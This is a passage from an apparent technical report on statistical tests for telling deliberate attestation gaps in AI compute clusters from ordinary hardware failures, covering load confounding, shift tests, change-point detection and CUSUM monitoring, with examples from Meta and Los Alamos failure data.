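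Ordinary faults follow workloads too, because heavy work stresses chips, technicians reboot nodes between jobs, and a failure can end the job running at the time. A timing test can show that gaps and workloads are related, but the verifier still has to find the cause.

### The share of gaps inside a window

The simplest test compares the share of gaps that begin during a phase with the share of time the phase takes up. Suppose the invented cluster runs a large training job on all its nodes for six days of a 30-day month. Those days are 20% of the month, so about 78 of the 390 gaps should begin then if gaps are unrelated to the workload, but the verifier counts 110.

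If there are *n* gaps in total and the window covers a share *p* of the time, the number of gaps in the window follows a binomial distribution with mean *np* and variance *np*(1 − *p*). The standard deviation here is √(390 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 7.9, so 110 gaps is about four standard deviations above the mean. The chance of 110 or more is about one in 16,000.

If the job used only some of the nodes, the verifier should measure time in node-hours. A six-day job on 500 of the 2,000 nodes uses 5% of the month's node-hours, so about 20 gaps should fall within it. The other 1,500 nodes are a useful comparison, because a heat wave or a network problem in those six days should affect them too.

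Testing for gaps at the start or end of a job requires narrower windows. If the operator launches ten jobs in a month and the verifier allows two hours around each launch, the windows cover 20 of the 720 hours. By chance, they should contain about 11 gaps, and would contain 17 or more 5% of the time. Because challenges are hourly, the windows can hardly be narrower than two hours.

The verifier should choose the windows before looking at the gaps. Testing three phases for each of the three forms of gap means nine tests, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one passes the 5% threshold by luck is 37%. The verifier should again merge simultaneous gaps, because a single switch failure during the six days would add 20 gaps, over half of the surplus of 32.

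### How heavy load can produce the same surplus

Load is a confounder in this test, meaning a factor linked to both of the things under comparison. It is high during the training run, and it may also make nodes fail more often. If heavy load multiplies the gap rate by *r*, the share of gaps that should fall in the window is

*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)

With *r* = 1.5 this comes to 27%, or 106 gaps, and the anomaly disappears.

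| Effect of heavy load on the gap rate | Gaps expected in the six days | Position of the observed 110 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 4.1 standard deviations above |
| 10% higher | 84 | 3.2 above |
| 30% higher | 96 | 1.7 above |
| 50% higher | 106 | 0.4 above |
| 100% higher | 130 | 2.1 below |

The gap rate during the run was 1.57 times the rate in the rest of the month, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.26 to 1.96. If load alone raised the gap rate by a factor in that range, it would explain the data without tampering.

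Allowing for load also lets an operator hide deliberate gaps. The 24 quieter days had 280 gaps, or 70 per six days. If the verifier allows for a 50% load effect and the true effect is zero, it will expect 105 gaps in the six-day run, and the operator can add 35 deliberate ones without exceeding that. The size of the load effect therefore matters more than the choice of test.

### Evidence that load and failures go together

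Nobody seems to have measured how load affects attestation gaps. Data on computer failures suggest that an effect of 50% is quite possible.

The Los Alamos supercomputers show the clearest cycles in failure rates. Schroeder and Gibson found that failures were twice as frequent at the busiest hours of the day as at the quietest hours of the night, and nearly twice as frequent on weekdays as at weekends. They rejected the explanation that staff had discovered night-time failures the next morning, because an automated system detected the failures and there was no peak on Mondays. An earlier study they cite found a fourfold difference between day and night.

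Schroeder and Gibson attributed the cycles to workload, but they inferred this from typical usage patterns rather than hourly load measurements. Technician visits, upgrades and cable accidents are also more common during working hours, so human activity may cause some of the difference.

A daily cycle in the failure rate, whatever its cause, can make job launches look suspicious. If the rate swings evenly between a low at night and a peak twice as high, the peak is a third above the daily average. If staff launch all ten jobs in the earlier example at peak hours, the windows should contain about 14 gaps instead of 11, and the chance of 17 or more rises from 5% to 28%.

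The kind of work seems to matter as well as the amount. On one Los Alamos system, three nodes that handled visualisation as well as computation made up 6% of the nodes but had 20% of the failures. El-Sayed and Schroeder (2013), in *Reading between the lines of failure logs*, compared the 50 heaviest users on each of two systems there. Some users had far more node failures per processor-day than others, even excluding crashes caused by the users' own software.

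The nearly threefold difference in failure rates between Meta's two clusters, which Kokolis and colleagues tentatively link to workload, may have a similar explanation. The clusters were about equally busy, with average utilisation of 83% and 85%. But the cluster with the higher failure rate trained large language models among other things, while the other specialised in computer vision and ran many single-GPU jobs. If workload caused the difference, a record of whether each node was busy or idle would not capture that effect.

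On Delta, staff noticed that timeouts of a control processor on the GPU were highly correlated with demanding machine-learning benchmarks. Cui and colleagues note that firmware bugs can also cause these timeouts. After 99% of the timeouts, the GPU either stopped working or timed out again, and staff had to reboot the node by hand. A load-related fault like this would probably leave an attestation gap. The paper doesn't give timeout rates with and without the benchmarks, so the size of the effect is unknown.

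Heat could link hardware failures to workload phases, but the evidence is mixed. El-Sayed and Schroeder found that neither a node's average temperature nor its maximum predicted hardware failures in the one Los Alamos system for which they had temperature readings. But on the day after a fan failure, a node was about 40 times as likely as usual to have a hardware failure. Power outages, power spikes and failed power supplies raised the risk of hardware failure by a factor of five to ten over the following month. Brief extremes may therefore damage hardware more than steady warmth does.

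AI training can produce such extremes. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), chips that work in step cause sudden changes in power and heat, with rise times below a millisecond. Common monitoring tools take readings too slowly to record the peaks, so they miss how the stress on a chip relates to the phase of a job. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* found changes in power draw and temperature before GPUs failed to replace faulty memory rows, but variation in workload made failing chips harder to distinguish from healthy ones.

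### Adding load to a regression

Poisson regression lets the verifier estimate the effects of load and phase together. For node *i* in hour *t*, the expected number of gaps is

*m*_*it* = (time monitored) × exp(*a* + *b* × load_*it* + *g* × phase_*it*)

where load runs from 0 to 1, and phase is 1 during the suspicious phase and 0 otherwise. A 50% load effect corresponds to *b* = ln 1.5, or 0.41. The quantity e^*g* is how many times higher the gap rate is during the phase than load alone would predict. The verifier tests whether *g* is greater than zero.

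In the six-day example, load was high only during the training run, so the verifier can't use the regression to tell whether load or something else about the run produced the extra gaps. The verifier needs data from periods of heavy load outside the suspicious phase or, better, a value of *b* from trusted sites, because deliberate gaps at the site under test can't inflate it.

In El-Sayed and Schroeder's regressions, whether load went with more or fewer outages depended on how load was measured. They modelled the number of outages on each node of one system using the node's temperature, position in the rack, utilisation and number of jobs run. In the Poisson model, 1,000 extra jobs went with about 49% more outages, but utilisation had a negative coefficient. If utilisation is in percent, as in the paper's plots, each extra percentage point went with about 2.6% fewer outages among nodes with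 the same number of jobs. They nevertheless conclude that busier nodes fail more.

Starting and stopping jobs may strain a node more than long hours of steady work, which would explain both coefficients. However, in both systems with job records, node 0 had many jobs and many failures, and staff said that such nodes usually served for logins or for launching jobs. Without node 0, the simple correlation between jobs and failures was no longer significant, although utilisation stayed significant in the regression. A verifier who uses a load effect estimated at another site needs to know how that site measured load and which nodes it included.

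Overdispersion can also create false results in a regression. Maximum temperature was significant in El-Sayed and Schroeder's Poisson model (p = 0.04) but not in their negative binomial model (p = 0.28). A Poisson model could make the phase of a workload look significant in the same way, so the negative binomial is the safer default.

### Each node as its own control

The self-controlled case series compares each node only with itself at other times. Medical statisticians developed it to study vaccine safety by analysing when events happened to each person instead of who had them. *The self-controlled case series method* (Whitaker, Farrington and colleagues, 2005) gives an example of ten children who had viral meningitis in their second year of life. Nine of them had a 21-day period of possible risk after a vaccination, and five of the ten cases fell in those periods. After allowing for age,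 the estimated risk was 12 times as high in those periods as at other times.

For chips, each node takes the place of a child and the phase of the workload takes the place of the risk period. Suppose node *i* has a gap rate of λ_*i* outside the phase and ρλ_*i* inside it, and spends *w*_*i* hours inside and *u*_*i* hours outside. If the node has one gap, the probability that it began inside the phase is

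ρλ_*i**w*_*i* / (ρλ_*i**w*_*i* + λ_*i**u*_*i*) = ρ*w*_*i* / (ρ*w*_*i* + *u*_*i*)

The node's own rate λ_*i* cancels, so a lemon node cannot distort the result just by failing often, and the verifier doesn't need to know how chip model or position in the building affects the rate. Multiplying the probabilities for all the gaps gives a likelihood, and the best estimate of ρ is the value that maximizes it. Nodes without gaps don't affect this estimate, so it would use only about 354 of the 2,000 nodes in the invented cluster.

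In the six-day example, every node has the same phase, so the method gives 1.57 again. It is more useful when jobs occupy different nodes on different days, because the verifier can then include a separate rate for each week to remove the effect of problems that affected the whole site.

Comparing each node with itself doesn't remove the effect of load, because a node's load changes over the month. A medical example suggests a way to check for this kind of confounding. *Self-controlled case series methods* (Petersen, Douglas and Whitaker, 2016) describes research on whether drugs that reduce stomach acid make an anti-clotting drug less effective. A comparison between patients found 30% more heart attacks among those who took both. But these patients also had more deaths unrelated to the heart or blood vessels, which suggested that they were less healthy to begin with. Comparing each patient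 with themselves showed no increase in heart attacks.

A verifier could also look at faults that tampering should not cause, such as burnt-out fans or power supplies that an inspector can examine. If these faults rose by half during the six days too, heavy load would be a good explanation for the extra gaps.

### Sliding one series along the other

The binomial test assumes that gaps are independent in time, apart from any effect of the workload. Real failure rates drift, so one bad day tends to follow another (autocorrelation). If the cluster's gap rate varies by about 20% from week to week for reasons unrelated to the job, the surplus of 32 gaps is only about two standard deviations instead of four.

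A circular-shift test allows for such drift:

1. Count the gaps that begin in each hour, and record the load in each hour.
2. Measure how closely they match, for example by counting the gaps that begin under heavy load.
3. Slide the load series along by some number of hours, moving whatever passes the end of the record to the beginning, and measure the match again.
4. Repeat for every permitted shift, and work out the p-value as in the permutation test for pods.

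Time-shifting the record of gaps against the record of workload phases changes their alignment but keeps the pattern within each record. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) describes this as a special case of the permutation test. Shuffling the hours freely would break up the weeks with many gaps and make chance matches look rarer than they are.

*A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) reports a simulation of pairs of unrelated series, each with only a 10% chance of switching to a random state at each step. Fisher's exact test, a standard test that assumes independent observations, usually found a relationship, while a shift test found one in only 10 of 1,000 simulations. Analysts sometimes try to remove the autocorrelation before using a standard test, but *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary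 time series* warns that this can produce many false positives.

Shift tests need long records. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) points out that small shifts leave the series almost aligned, and that a short record offers too few larger ones. The paper is about brain recordings, but the invented cluster has the same problem. A month allows 720 hourly shifts but contains only five separate six-day blocks. The real alignment can therefore be compared with only about four independent alternatives, so even a perfect match would be weak evidence.

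Joining the end of the record to its beginning can also cause problems. *Tablet-Camera Iris Landmarks and EEG/PPG-Derived Arousal Indices During Naturalistic Reading*, which used the test on eye and brain measurements, notes that slow drift creates an artificial jump at the join. The record of a new cluster whose failure rate falls steadily would have such a jump.

A year of data with a dozen irregularly spaced training runs would be much better. The verifier could then shift the load only by whole weeks, which keeps the days of the week aligned and removes the effect of the working week. That leaves 51 shifts, so the smallest possible p-value is one in 52, or about 2%. But if the operator starts a run every four weeks, every fourth shift lines the runs up again and makes a real relationship harder to detect.

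### Failures that start and end jobs

Hardware failures can also produce an extremely strong match between gaps and workload phases without any tampering, because a failure can itself change the workload (reverse causation). At Meta, a job on 1,024 GPUs failed every 7.9 hours on average, so a six-day run of that size would fail about 18 times. The scheduler automatically requeues the job after each hardware failure. If each failure also interrupted attestations, the records would show about 18 job endings that coincide with gaps, and probably many restarts soon afterwards. Smaller jobs that the scheduler stops to make room for the restart would end at about the same time.

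Routine maintenance adds gaps after jobs end. When one of Meta's health checks finds a less serious fault, the scheduler lets the current job finish before it removes the node for repair. Delta's staff similarly stop sending new jobs to a faulty node, wait for running jobs to finish and then reboot it. In one case this took 23 hours. A verifier should therefore expect a careful operator to have gaps just after jobs end, even though an operator who wants to erase a log would choose the same moment.

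Reverse causation also biases the self-controlled method, which assumes that an event (here, a gap) does not affect later exposure (a job). A node under repair cannot start a job, so there will be too few gaps just before jobs begin. This lowers the apparent normal rate and makes the rate during jobs look too high by comparison. Petersen and colleagues recommend treating the time just before exposure as a separate period. One vaccine study set aside the 14 days before vaccination, because doctors postpone it when a child has an infection. For a cluster, a day or two might be enough if repairs are short.

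The bias also arises if a gap ends the node's part in the job. Suppose each node should spend six days of the month in a run, gaps are equally likely at any time, and any gap during the run permanently removes the node from it. Nodes with gaps during the run then spend less time in it than planned. For nodes with one gap each, the method would estimate a gap rate during the run 14% above normal, even though there is no real difference.

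The verifier can avoid this second bias by using the planned schedule. It could ask the operator to declare the start and end of each large run in advance, define the phases by those times and ignore unplanned restarts. More frequent challenges would also help to show which came first. Kokolis and colleagues attribute a job failure to a hardware fault if they detect the fault in the job's last ten minutes or within five minutes after it ends. Hourly challenges can't show the order of events this close together, but challenges every five minutes often could.

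### Checking the operator's account of the workload

All these tests rely on workload records that usually come from the operator. A dishonest operator can exaggerate the load, leave a hidden job out of the log, or move the recorded start of a run away from a group of gaps. Even an honest log may be too crude. If load readings are so noisy that a regression picks up only half of a true 50% effect on the logarithmic scale, the verifier will expect 91 gaps in the six-day run instead of 106. The observed 110 would then be 2.2 standard deviations too high, and an honest site could look suspicious.

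Independent power measurements could test some of the operator's claims. Suppose each busy node in the earlier pod, where 16 of the 20 nodes went silent, draws 10 kilowatts. If the operator really switched those 16 off for repair and the other four kept working, the pod should draw about 40 kilowatts. A reading near 200 kilowatts would contradict the operator's account. A meter for the whole site would be much less useful, because the missing 160 kilowatts would be less than 1% of the total.

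Power readings are less informative if the operator blames a failed switch, since the nodes could innocently have continued their declared job. An operator can also run pointless calculations to make a quiet period look busy. That would use electricity and chip time, but a meter cannot distinguish it from real training. The meter has to belong to the verifier or a third party, or at least resist alteration. Readings every few minutes could confirm the broad phases of a run but would miss the short power peaks that may damage chips.

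Network measurements could also show how the nodes worked together. A training job spread over several pods should produce heavy, regular traffic between them, and counters on the connecting links could measure its volume without capturing its content. If nodes exchange that much traffic while logged as idle or broken, the operator would need to explain the discrepancy. But a job that fits inside one rack may send almost no traffic over links outside it. No public study seems to have tested whether power or network data can expose a false workload log at a site that uses attestation.

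An operator who knows about the timing tests can disconnect nodes several days before a hidden job and reconnect them several days after it, so that the start and end of the gaps have no clear connection with the job. But the gaps would then last much longer, and the operator would need a believable reason for slow repairs.

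## Detecting a change in the gap rate over time

Tests of spread, position and workload timing can all miss a simple rise in the number of gaps. If a site's daily average goes from 13 to 16 and the extra gaps fall evenly across its pods, the main sign is the date the rate rose, which statisticians call a change point.

A verifier can look for a change in the gap rate in a finished record, such as the last 60 days, or watch the counts as they arrive and raise an alarm when they seem too high. The two tasks need different methods, because a verifier who checks every day has many more chances to raise a false alarm.

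In this section, the dispersion index measures how the site's daily totals vary over time, not how counts vary between pods. Lemon nodes with steady rates do not raise it, because the sum of independent Poisson counts is also Poisson. But the earlier example of one pod-wide switch failure a month gives an index of about 2, as does a daily rate that varies by about 28% around its average.

### Testing for a trend

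The Laplace test checks whether gaps tend to fall late or early in a record. If the rate is constant, each gap is equally likely to begin at any time in a record of length *T*, so the average starting time should be close to *T*/2. For *n* gaps at times *t*_*i*, the test statistic is

*U* = Σ (*t*_*i* − *T*/2) / (*T* √(*n*/12))

If the rate has no trend, *U* approximately follows a standard normal distribution. *A Review on Trend Tests for Failure Data Analysis* (Tsang, 2012) gives limits of −1.96 and 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. A high value means the rate is rising.

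Suppose the invented cluster has 13 gaps a day for 30 days and 16 a day for the next 30. The average start time of the gaps is then day 31.6 instead of day 30, and *U* is 2.6. With only 15 days at each rate, *U* would be 1.9, just inside the limits.

Overdispersion makes *U* vary more than it would under the normal distribution. The Lewis–Robinson test corrects for this by dividing *U* by the coefficient of variation of the intervals between gaps, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Hourly challenges are too infrequent to measure these intervals across a whole cluster, but dividing *U* by the square root of the dispersion index has much the same effect. With an index of 2, the 60-day result falls from 2.6 to 1.9 and is no longer significant.

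A growing cluster can also produce a false trend, since more nodes have more gaps. Tsang describes a pooled test by Cox and Lewis that avoids this. It compares the gaps in each series with the midpoint of that series, then adds up the differences:

*U* = Σ_*j* Σ_*i* (*t*_*ij* − *T*_*j*/2) / √(Σ_*j* *n*_*j* *T*_*j*²/12)

Here *j* could stand for a pod, with *n*_*j* gaps in the *T*_*j* days since it entered service. Each pod can have its own rate. Cox and Lewis used the test on air-conditioner failures in several aircraft.

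The Laplace test works poorly when the rate changes direction. Lindqvist (2014), in *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis*, warns that *U* may stay moderate when the rate falls and later rises, and the same problem arises when it rises and later falls. For example, if all the extra gaps occur in the middle 20 days of the 60, *U* averages zero no matter how many there are.

The choice of trend test can also decide the result, so a verifier who could choose the test after seeing the data could often determine the outcome. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a guide from NIST, the US standards institute, describes a prototype that failed ten times in 1,500 hours while engineers were improving it. A test designed for power-law trends gives a p-value of about 1.1% for the improvement. A test that counts how often a later interval is longer than an earlier one is just significant at the 5% level. The Laplace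 statistic for the same failures is −1.33, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 9%.

### Searching for the date of a change

If the verifier suspects a sudden jump, a likelihood ratio uses the data better than a trend test. Suppose *n*₁ gaps occur in the first *s* days and *n*₂ in the remaining *T* − *s* days, with *n* in total. The ratio compares two rates that change on day *s* with one constant rate:

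log LR(*s*) = *n*₁ ln(*n*₁/*s*) + *n*₂ ln(*n*₂/(*T* − *s*)) − *n* ln(*n*/*T*)

For 390 gaps in the first 30 days and 480 in the next 30, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is 4.66, so the data are about 106 times more probable with a change on day 30 than without one. The general test that NIST describes doubles this logarithm, giving 9.3, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution, here with one degree of freedom. If the rate had not changed, a value this large would occur about 0.2% of the time.

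That figure is correct only if the verifier chose day 30 before looking at the data, perhaps because the operator installed new software then. Usually the verifier computes the ratio for every possible date and keeps the highest, so the chi-squared distribution no longer applies. The verifier can correct for the search with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the 60 daily counts and reruns the search after each shuffle. If the search covers every date from day 6 to day 54, the p-value in the example rises from 0.2% to about 3%.

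Shuffling whole days preserves the variation from day to day. With a dispersion index of 2, chance would produce a jump this convincing in roughly one record in four. If days with many gaps tend to follow one another, the verifier should shuffle whole weeks instead, which requires a longer record.

The search also estimates when the change happened, but the estimate is imprecise if the change is small. By a standard approximation for long records, the search can date a rise from 13 to 16 gaps a day only to within about 18 days either way, with 95% confidence. It could date a rise from 13 to 35 almost to the day.

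### Watching the daily count

For live monitoring, the classic method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Each day the verifier adds the number of gaps *x*(*t*) to a running total and subtracts a reference value *k*:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*)

The total *S* can't fall below zero, so a month with few gaps does not offset later gaps. The verifier raises an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold *h*.

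The best reference value lies between the normal rate and the rate the verifier wants to detect. For Poisson counts, it is the difference between the two rates divided by the difference between their logarithms. For a rise from 13 to 16 gaps a day, this gives 3 / ln(16/13), or about 14.5. If five days have 12, 17, 16, 13 and 19 gaps, the values of *S* after each day are 0, 2.5, 4, 2.5 and 7. *S* tends to fall back towards zero when the rate is 13 gaps a day, and rises by an average of 1.5 a day when the rate is 16.

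Engineers judge a CUSUM by its average run length, the average time from the start of monitoring to an alarm. They don't use the probability of ever raising a false alarm, because a CUSUM that runs for long enough will eventually raise one. When nothing has changed, the average run length is the average time between false alarms. *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart* points out that the run length after a real change matters too, since neither figure alone describes how well a CUSUM performs.

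With a threshold of 20, the average time between false alarms is about 500 days if the counts are Poisson, so there is about an even chance of a false alarm within any one year. The average time is much shorter if the counts are overdispersed.

| Dispersion index of daily counts | Threshold *h* | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Poisson) | 20 | About 500 days | About 13 days |
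| 2 | 20 | About 70 days | About 11 days |
| 2 | 37 | About 500 days | About 22 days |

These values come from a standard approximation that uses negative binomial counts for the index of 2. A verifier who wrongly assumed Poisson counts would get about five false alarms a year instead of fewer than one. Raising the threshold to 37 restores the longer interval between false alarms but adds more than a week to the detection time.

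Other tests built for Poisson counts have the same weakness. *Bayesian Superiority in On/Off analysis* (2026) applied several classical and Bayesian tests for physics experiments to simulated negative binomial background counts that contained no signal. The false-alarm rates of all the tests rose as the overdispersion increased.

An error in the estimated normal rate has a similar effect. If the true average is 13.5 gaps a day instead of 13, the time between false alarms at a threshold of 20 drops from about 500 days to about 180. A month of data cannot rule out such an error, because the standard error of its average is 0.66 gaps a day. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, studied this problem with normally distributed data. They used a threshold that would give an average run length of 100 if the mean were known exactly.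 When they estimated the mean from past observations, the average run length often differed substantially from 100, even with 1,000 observations.

Their remedy is to resample the past data many times, see how much the required threshold varies, and raise it enough to guarantee the intended run length with, say, 90% probability. In their simulations, this delayed the detection of real changes only modestly.

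After an alarm, the verifier has to decide where to restart the chart. *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart* (2016) covers charts with a "headstart", meaning that they start above zero. After an inconclusive inspection, a headstart would bring the next alarm sooner if the problem persisted, but it would also cause more false alarms.

The verifier could also run a separate chart for each pod, which would detect a local rise much faster than a chart of the site total. But 100 independent charts with a run length of 500 days each would together produce a false alarm about every five days. To keep the site to one false alarm every 500 days, each chart would need a run length of about 50,000 days.

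A change may also alter how much the counts vary without altering their average. Most research on charts for Poisson counts assumes that the counts stay Poisson after the change, according to *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023). The paper proposes moving-average charts that can be adapted to other kinds of change, which might help if gaps started to arrive in groups.

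### Estimating the time since the last change

A CUSUM gives an alarm but no probability that the rate has changed. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, provide a method that does. Each day it updates the probability of every possible value of *r*, the time since the last change. (They call this the "run length", which has nothing to do with the average run length of a control chart.)

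The method starts from an assumed chance *H* of a change on any given day. For daily gap counts it works as follows:

1. For each possible *r*, use the last *r* days to predict today's count.
2. Multiply the probability of that *r* by the probability it gave to the count that occurred.
3. Move a share 1 − *H* of the result to *r* + 1, which means the current period continues.
4. Move the remaining share *H* to zero, which means a new period begins.
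5. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

With Poisson counts and a gamma distribution for the unknown rate, the prediction in the first step follows a negative binomial distribution, which has a simple formula. The calculation needed each day grows with the length of the record, but dropping very improbable values of *r* keeps it small.

Adams and MacKay applied the method to coal mine explosions that killed ten or more men between 1851 and 1962. They modelled weekly explosions as a Poisson process, assuming that the rate changed every 1,000 weeks on average, and marked the Coal Mines Regulations Act of 1887 on their chart for comparison. A verifier could similarly mark software updates and repairs on a chart of gap rates.

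The method responds more slowly if the verifier assumes that changes are rare. Suppose the verifier expects one change a year and knows that the new rate would be 16 gaps a day. The odds against a change on any particular day start at about 364 to 1. Each day at the new rate multiplies the odds in favour by about 1.4 on average, so they take about 18 days to become even. The wait is shorter if the verifier adds up the probabilities of neighbouring dates, and longer if it doesn't know the new rate. An operator and a verifier who assume different frequencies of change would therefore reach different conclusions from the same gaps.

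### Tests that remain valid under daily checks

Repeating an ordinary test every day produces far too many false alarms. If the verifier runs a two-sided 5% test each evening on all the data so far, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches about 32% after 50 evenings and keeps rising as long as monitoring continues.

An e-process avoids this problem. It is a running score that starts at 1 and is never negative. Under the null model, its average is at most 1 no matter when the verifier decides to stop. The score resembles the money of a gambler who bets against the null model at fair odds. If the null model is true, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the verifier looks.

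For the invented cluster, the verifier could multiply the score each day by

*L*(*t*) = (16/13)^*x*(*t*) × e^(−3)

This is the likelihood ratio between rates of 16 and 13 gaps a day. A day with 13 gaps multiplies the score by 0.74, and a day with 20 gaps multiplies it by 3.2. If the rate is 16 from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 11 days on average.

But if the rate rises only after 100 normal days, the score will by then have shrunk so much that it needs about three more months to get back to 1. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new e-process every day and combining them. One version adds them up:

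*R*(*t*) = (1 + *R*(*t* − 1)) × *L*(*t*)

Under the null model, *R* grows by 1 a day on average, so its average value at the time of an alarm equals the average number of days until the alarm. If the verifier raises an alarm only when *R* reaches 500, the average time between false alarms is at least 500 days. This guarantee is exact, unlike the approximate run lengths of the CUSUM.

The formula for *L* assumes that the verifier knows the new rate. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains how to handle an unknown rate by averaging several detectors, each designed for a different size of change. The normal rate may also be uncertain, and *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes a related method for detecting a change in the average from any value to any other. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026)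 develops detectors for cases where the same set of distributions is possible before and after the change.

These methods remain valid under frequent checking only if the null model is correct. If the daily counts average 13 but have a dispersion index of 2, the factor *L* averages about 1.5 instead of 1. The average score then tends to grow rapidly even though the rate has not changed, and the guarantee no longer holds. The verifier would have to build the detector from a null model that allows for the overdispersion, which would make detection slower.

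### How long a small excess takes to detect

A simple formula gives the number of days needed to detect a steady excess when the normal rate is known:

days = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × dispersion index × daily mean / excess²

The values *z*₁ and *z*₂ come from the normal distribution and depend on the two error rates. For a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and 90% power, they are 1.64 and 1.28. The formula follows from comparing the total excess, which grows in proportion to the number of days, with the random variation in the total, which grows only with the square root of the number of days.

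| Excess over 13 gaps a day | Days needed, Poisson | Days needed, index of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (2.6 a day) | 16 | 33 |
| 10% (1.3 a day) | 66 | 132 |
| 5% (0.65 a day) | 264 | 527 |

Halving the excess quadruples the time needed to detect it, so small, steady excesses are hardest to detect. The formula applies to one test at the end of a fixed period, and a verifier who checks daily would generally need longer. If bad days come in runs, the verifier should also use the dispersion index of monthly totals, which will be higher than the index of daily totals.

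In practice, the verifier does not know the normal rate exactly. If the baseline has a standard error of *u* gaps a day, the smallest excess that the test can detect with the same error rates after *N* days is

(*z*₁ + *z*₂) × √(dispersion index × daily mean / *N* + *u*²)

More days of monitoring shrink the first term under the square root but not the second, so the smallest detectable excess never falls below about 2.9*u*. If the baseline rate is uncertain by 5%, that minimum is about 15%, and the verifier cannot reliably detect a 10% excess however long it monitors the site. To detect one, it would need to know the baseline rate to within about 3.4%.

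More data from trusted sites can reduce *u*, provided their normal rates are similar to the tested site's. The nearly threefold difference between Meta's two clusters suggests that an uncertainty of 3.4% would be very hard to achieve this way. A verifier could instead use the site's own past as the baseline, but would then have to assume that its rate would otherwise have stayed the same.

### Innocent changes at Meta

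Failure rates at Meta varied over time. RSC-1 averaged 6.5 failures per 1,000 node-days, but Kokolis and colleagues plotted a 30-day rolling average that ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5. In the invented 2,000-node cluster, that would be about 5 to 35 gaps a day.

Several problems caused the swings. In late 2023, a driver bug was the main source of job failures on RSC-1 until a patch fixed it. In spring 2024, Meta added a health check for missing file-system mounts, and the check began taking nodes out of service. Early that summer, a few nodes had a burst of failures in their InfiniBand links, the fast network connections used for training. The burst temporarily raised the failure rate on both clusters.

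Kokolis and colleagues note that new health checks tend to raise the apparent failure rate because they reveal problems that were probably already there. A new check would add gaps in the attestations if staff shut down nodes that fail it, but not if it only records the fault.

A CUSUM set up for 13 gaps a day would probably raise an alarm within a day or two of a jump to 35. The alarm would correctly signal a change in the rate, but it would not indicate tampering. With several such episodes in 11 months, innocent changes could easily cause more alarms than chance does at a run length of 500 days. The chart would also be too insensitive in quiet periods, since a rate that had fallen to 5 gaps a day could double without causing an alarm.

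The rolling average makes it hard to tell when the rate changed, because it turns a sudden jump into a gradual rise over 30 days. It also flattens short peaks, so daily rates on RSC-1 may have gone well above 17.5. A verifier should look for change points in the daily counts instead.

### Dating and explaining a jump

Maintenance records can suggest a cause, but a matching date alone is weak evidence. Suppose a site makes one notable change a week, such as a driver update or a cable replacement, on random days. If the verifier can date a jump only to within 18 days either way, at least one change will almost certainly fall in that period by chance. Even if the verifier can date the jump to within a day either way, the probability is about 35%.

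A better explanation also predicts which nodes the jump affects and when it ends. The problems at Meta would probably have left different patterns in a record of attestation gaps.

| Cause of the jump | Nodes with more gaps | When the rate should fall again | Comparison sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver bug | Those running the faulty version, in the order they received it | After the patch | Similar rise at sites with the same version |
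| New health check | Those that fail the check | After staff have repaired the faults it found | No rise at sites without the check |
| A few bad network links | Those connected to the links | After staff replace or bypass the links | Usually no rise |

The verifier can use the signed measurements to date each chip's firmware updates without relying on the operator. Drivers run on the server, so their updates may not appear in those measurements, in which case the verifier needs the operator's records. Records filed before the jump in the gap rate are more convincing than an explanation written after the verifier asks about it.

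Comparison sites help to separate a local cause from a common one. Suppose site A goes from 390 gaps in one month to 480 in the next, while site B goes from 390 to 470. Site A's rate has risen by a factor of 1.23 and site B's by 1.21, so relative to site B, site A has risen by only 2%. The standard error of this comparison, on a log scale, is

√(1/390 + 1/480 + 1/390 + 1/470)

or about 10%. The result is therefore consistent with a shared cause, though it can't rule out an extra rise of 10% or so at site A.

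If site B had stayed at 390, site A's relative rise would be 23%, which is about two standard errors above zero, or only about one and a half if both sites had a dispersion index of 2. Using several comparison sites would make the estimate more precise, but they need similar chips and software, and their workloads must not have changed in ways that would explain the difference.

The comparison would be stronger if an unrelated operator ran the second site, using the same chips and driver. The InfiniBand failures affected both of Meta's clusters, and a single operator could also deliberately cause gaps at two sites at once.

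Once the verifier has confirmed an innocent cause, it can restart the chart with a new baseline. Updating the baseline automatically would avoid many repeated alarms, but it would also gradually include deliberate gaps in the baseline. The verifier should therefore keep the old baseline until it has an explanation, even if the alarms continue.

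## Deliberate and accidental gaps in other monitoring networks

Nobody appears to have published data on attestation gaps with known causes, which would be the best check on these tests. But analysts have had to tell deliberate gaps from accidental ones in data from air-pollution monitors, national internet connections, fishing vessels and nuclear test detectors. The conclusions they could draw depended heavily on how much they knew about the true causes.

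### Pollution monitors and bad-air alerts

US states run the air-pollution monitors that show whether they meet federal limits, and a county that exceeds the limits faces expensive restrictions on its factories. A monitor is typically allowed to miss up to a quarter of its scheduled samples, and federal regulators ignore the missing days. A state agency could lower a county's measured average by not measuring on the worst days. Many of these agencies also forecast air quality, so they can predict which days those will be.

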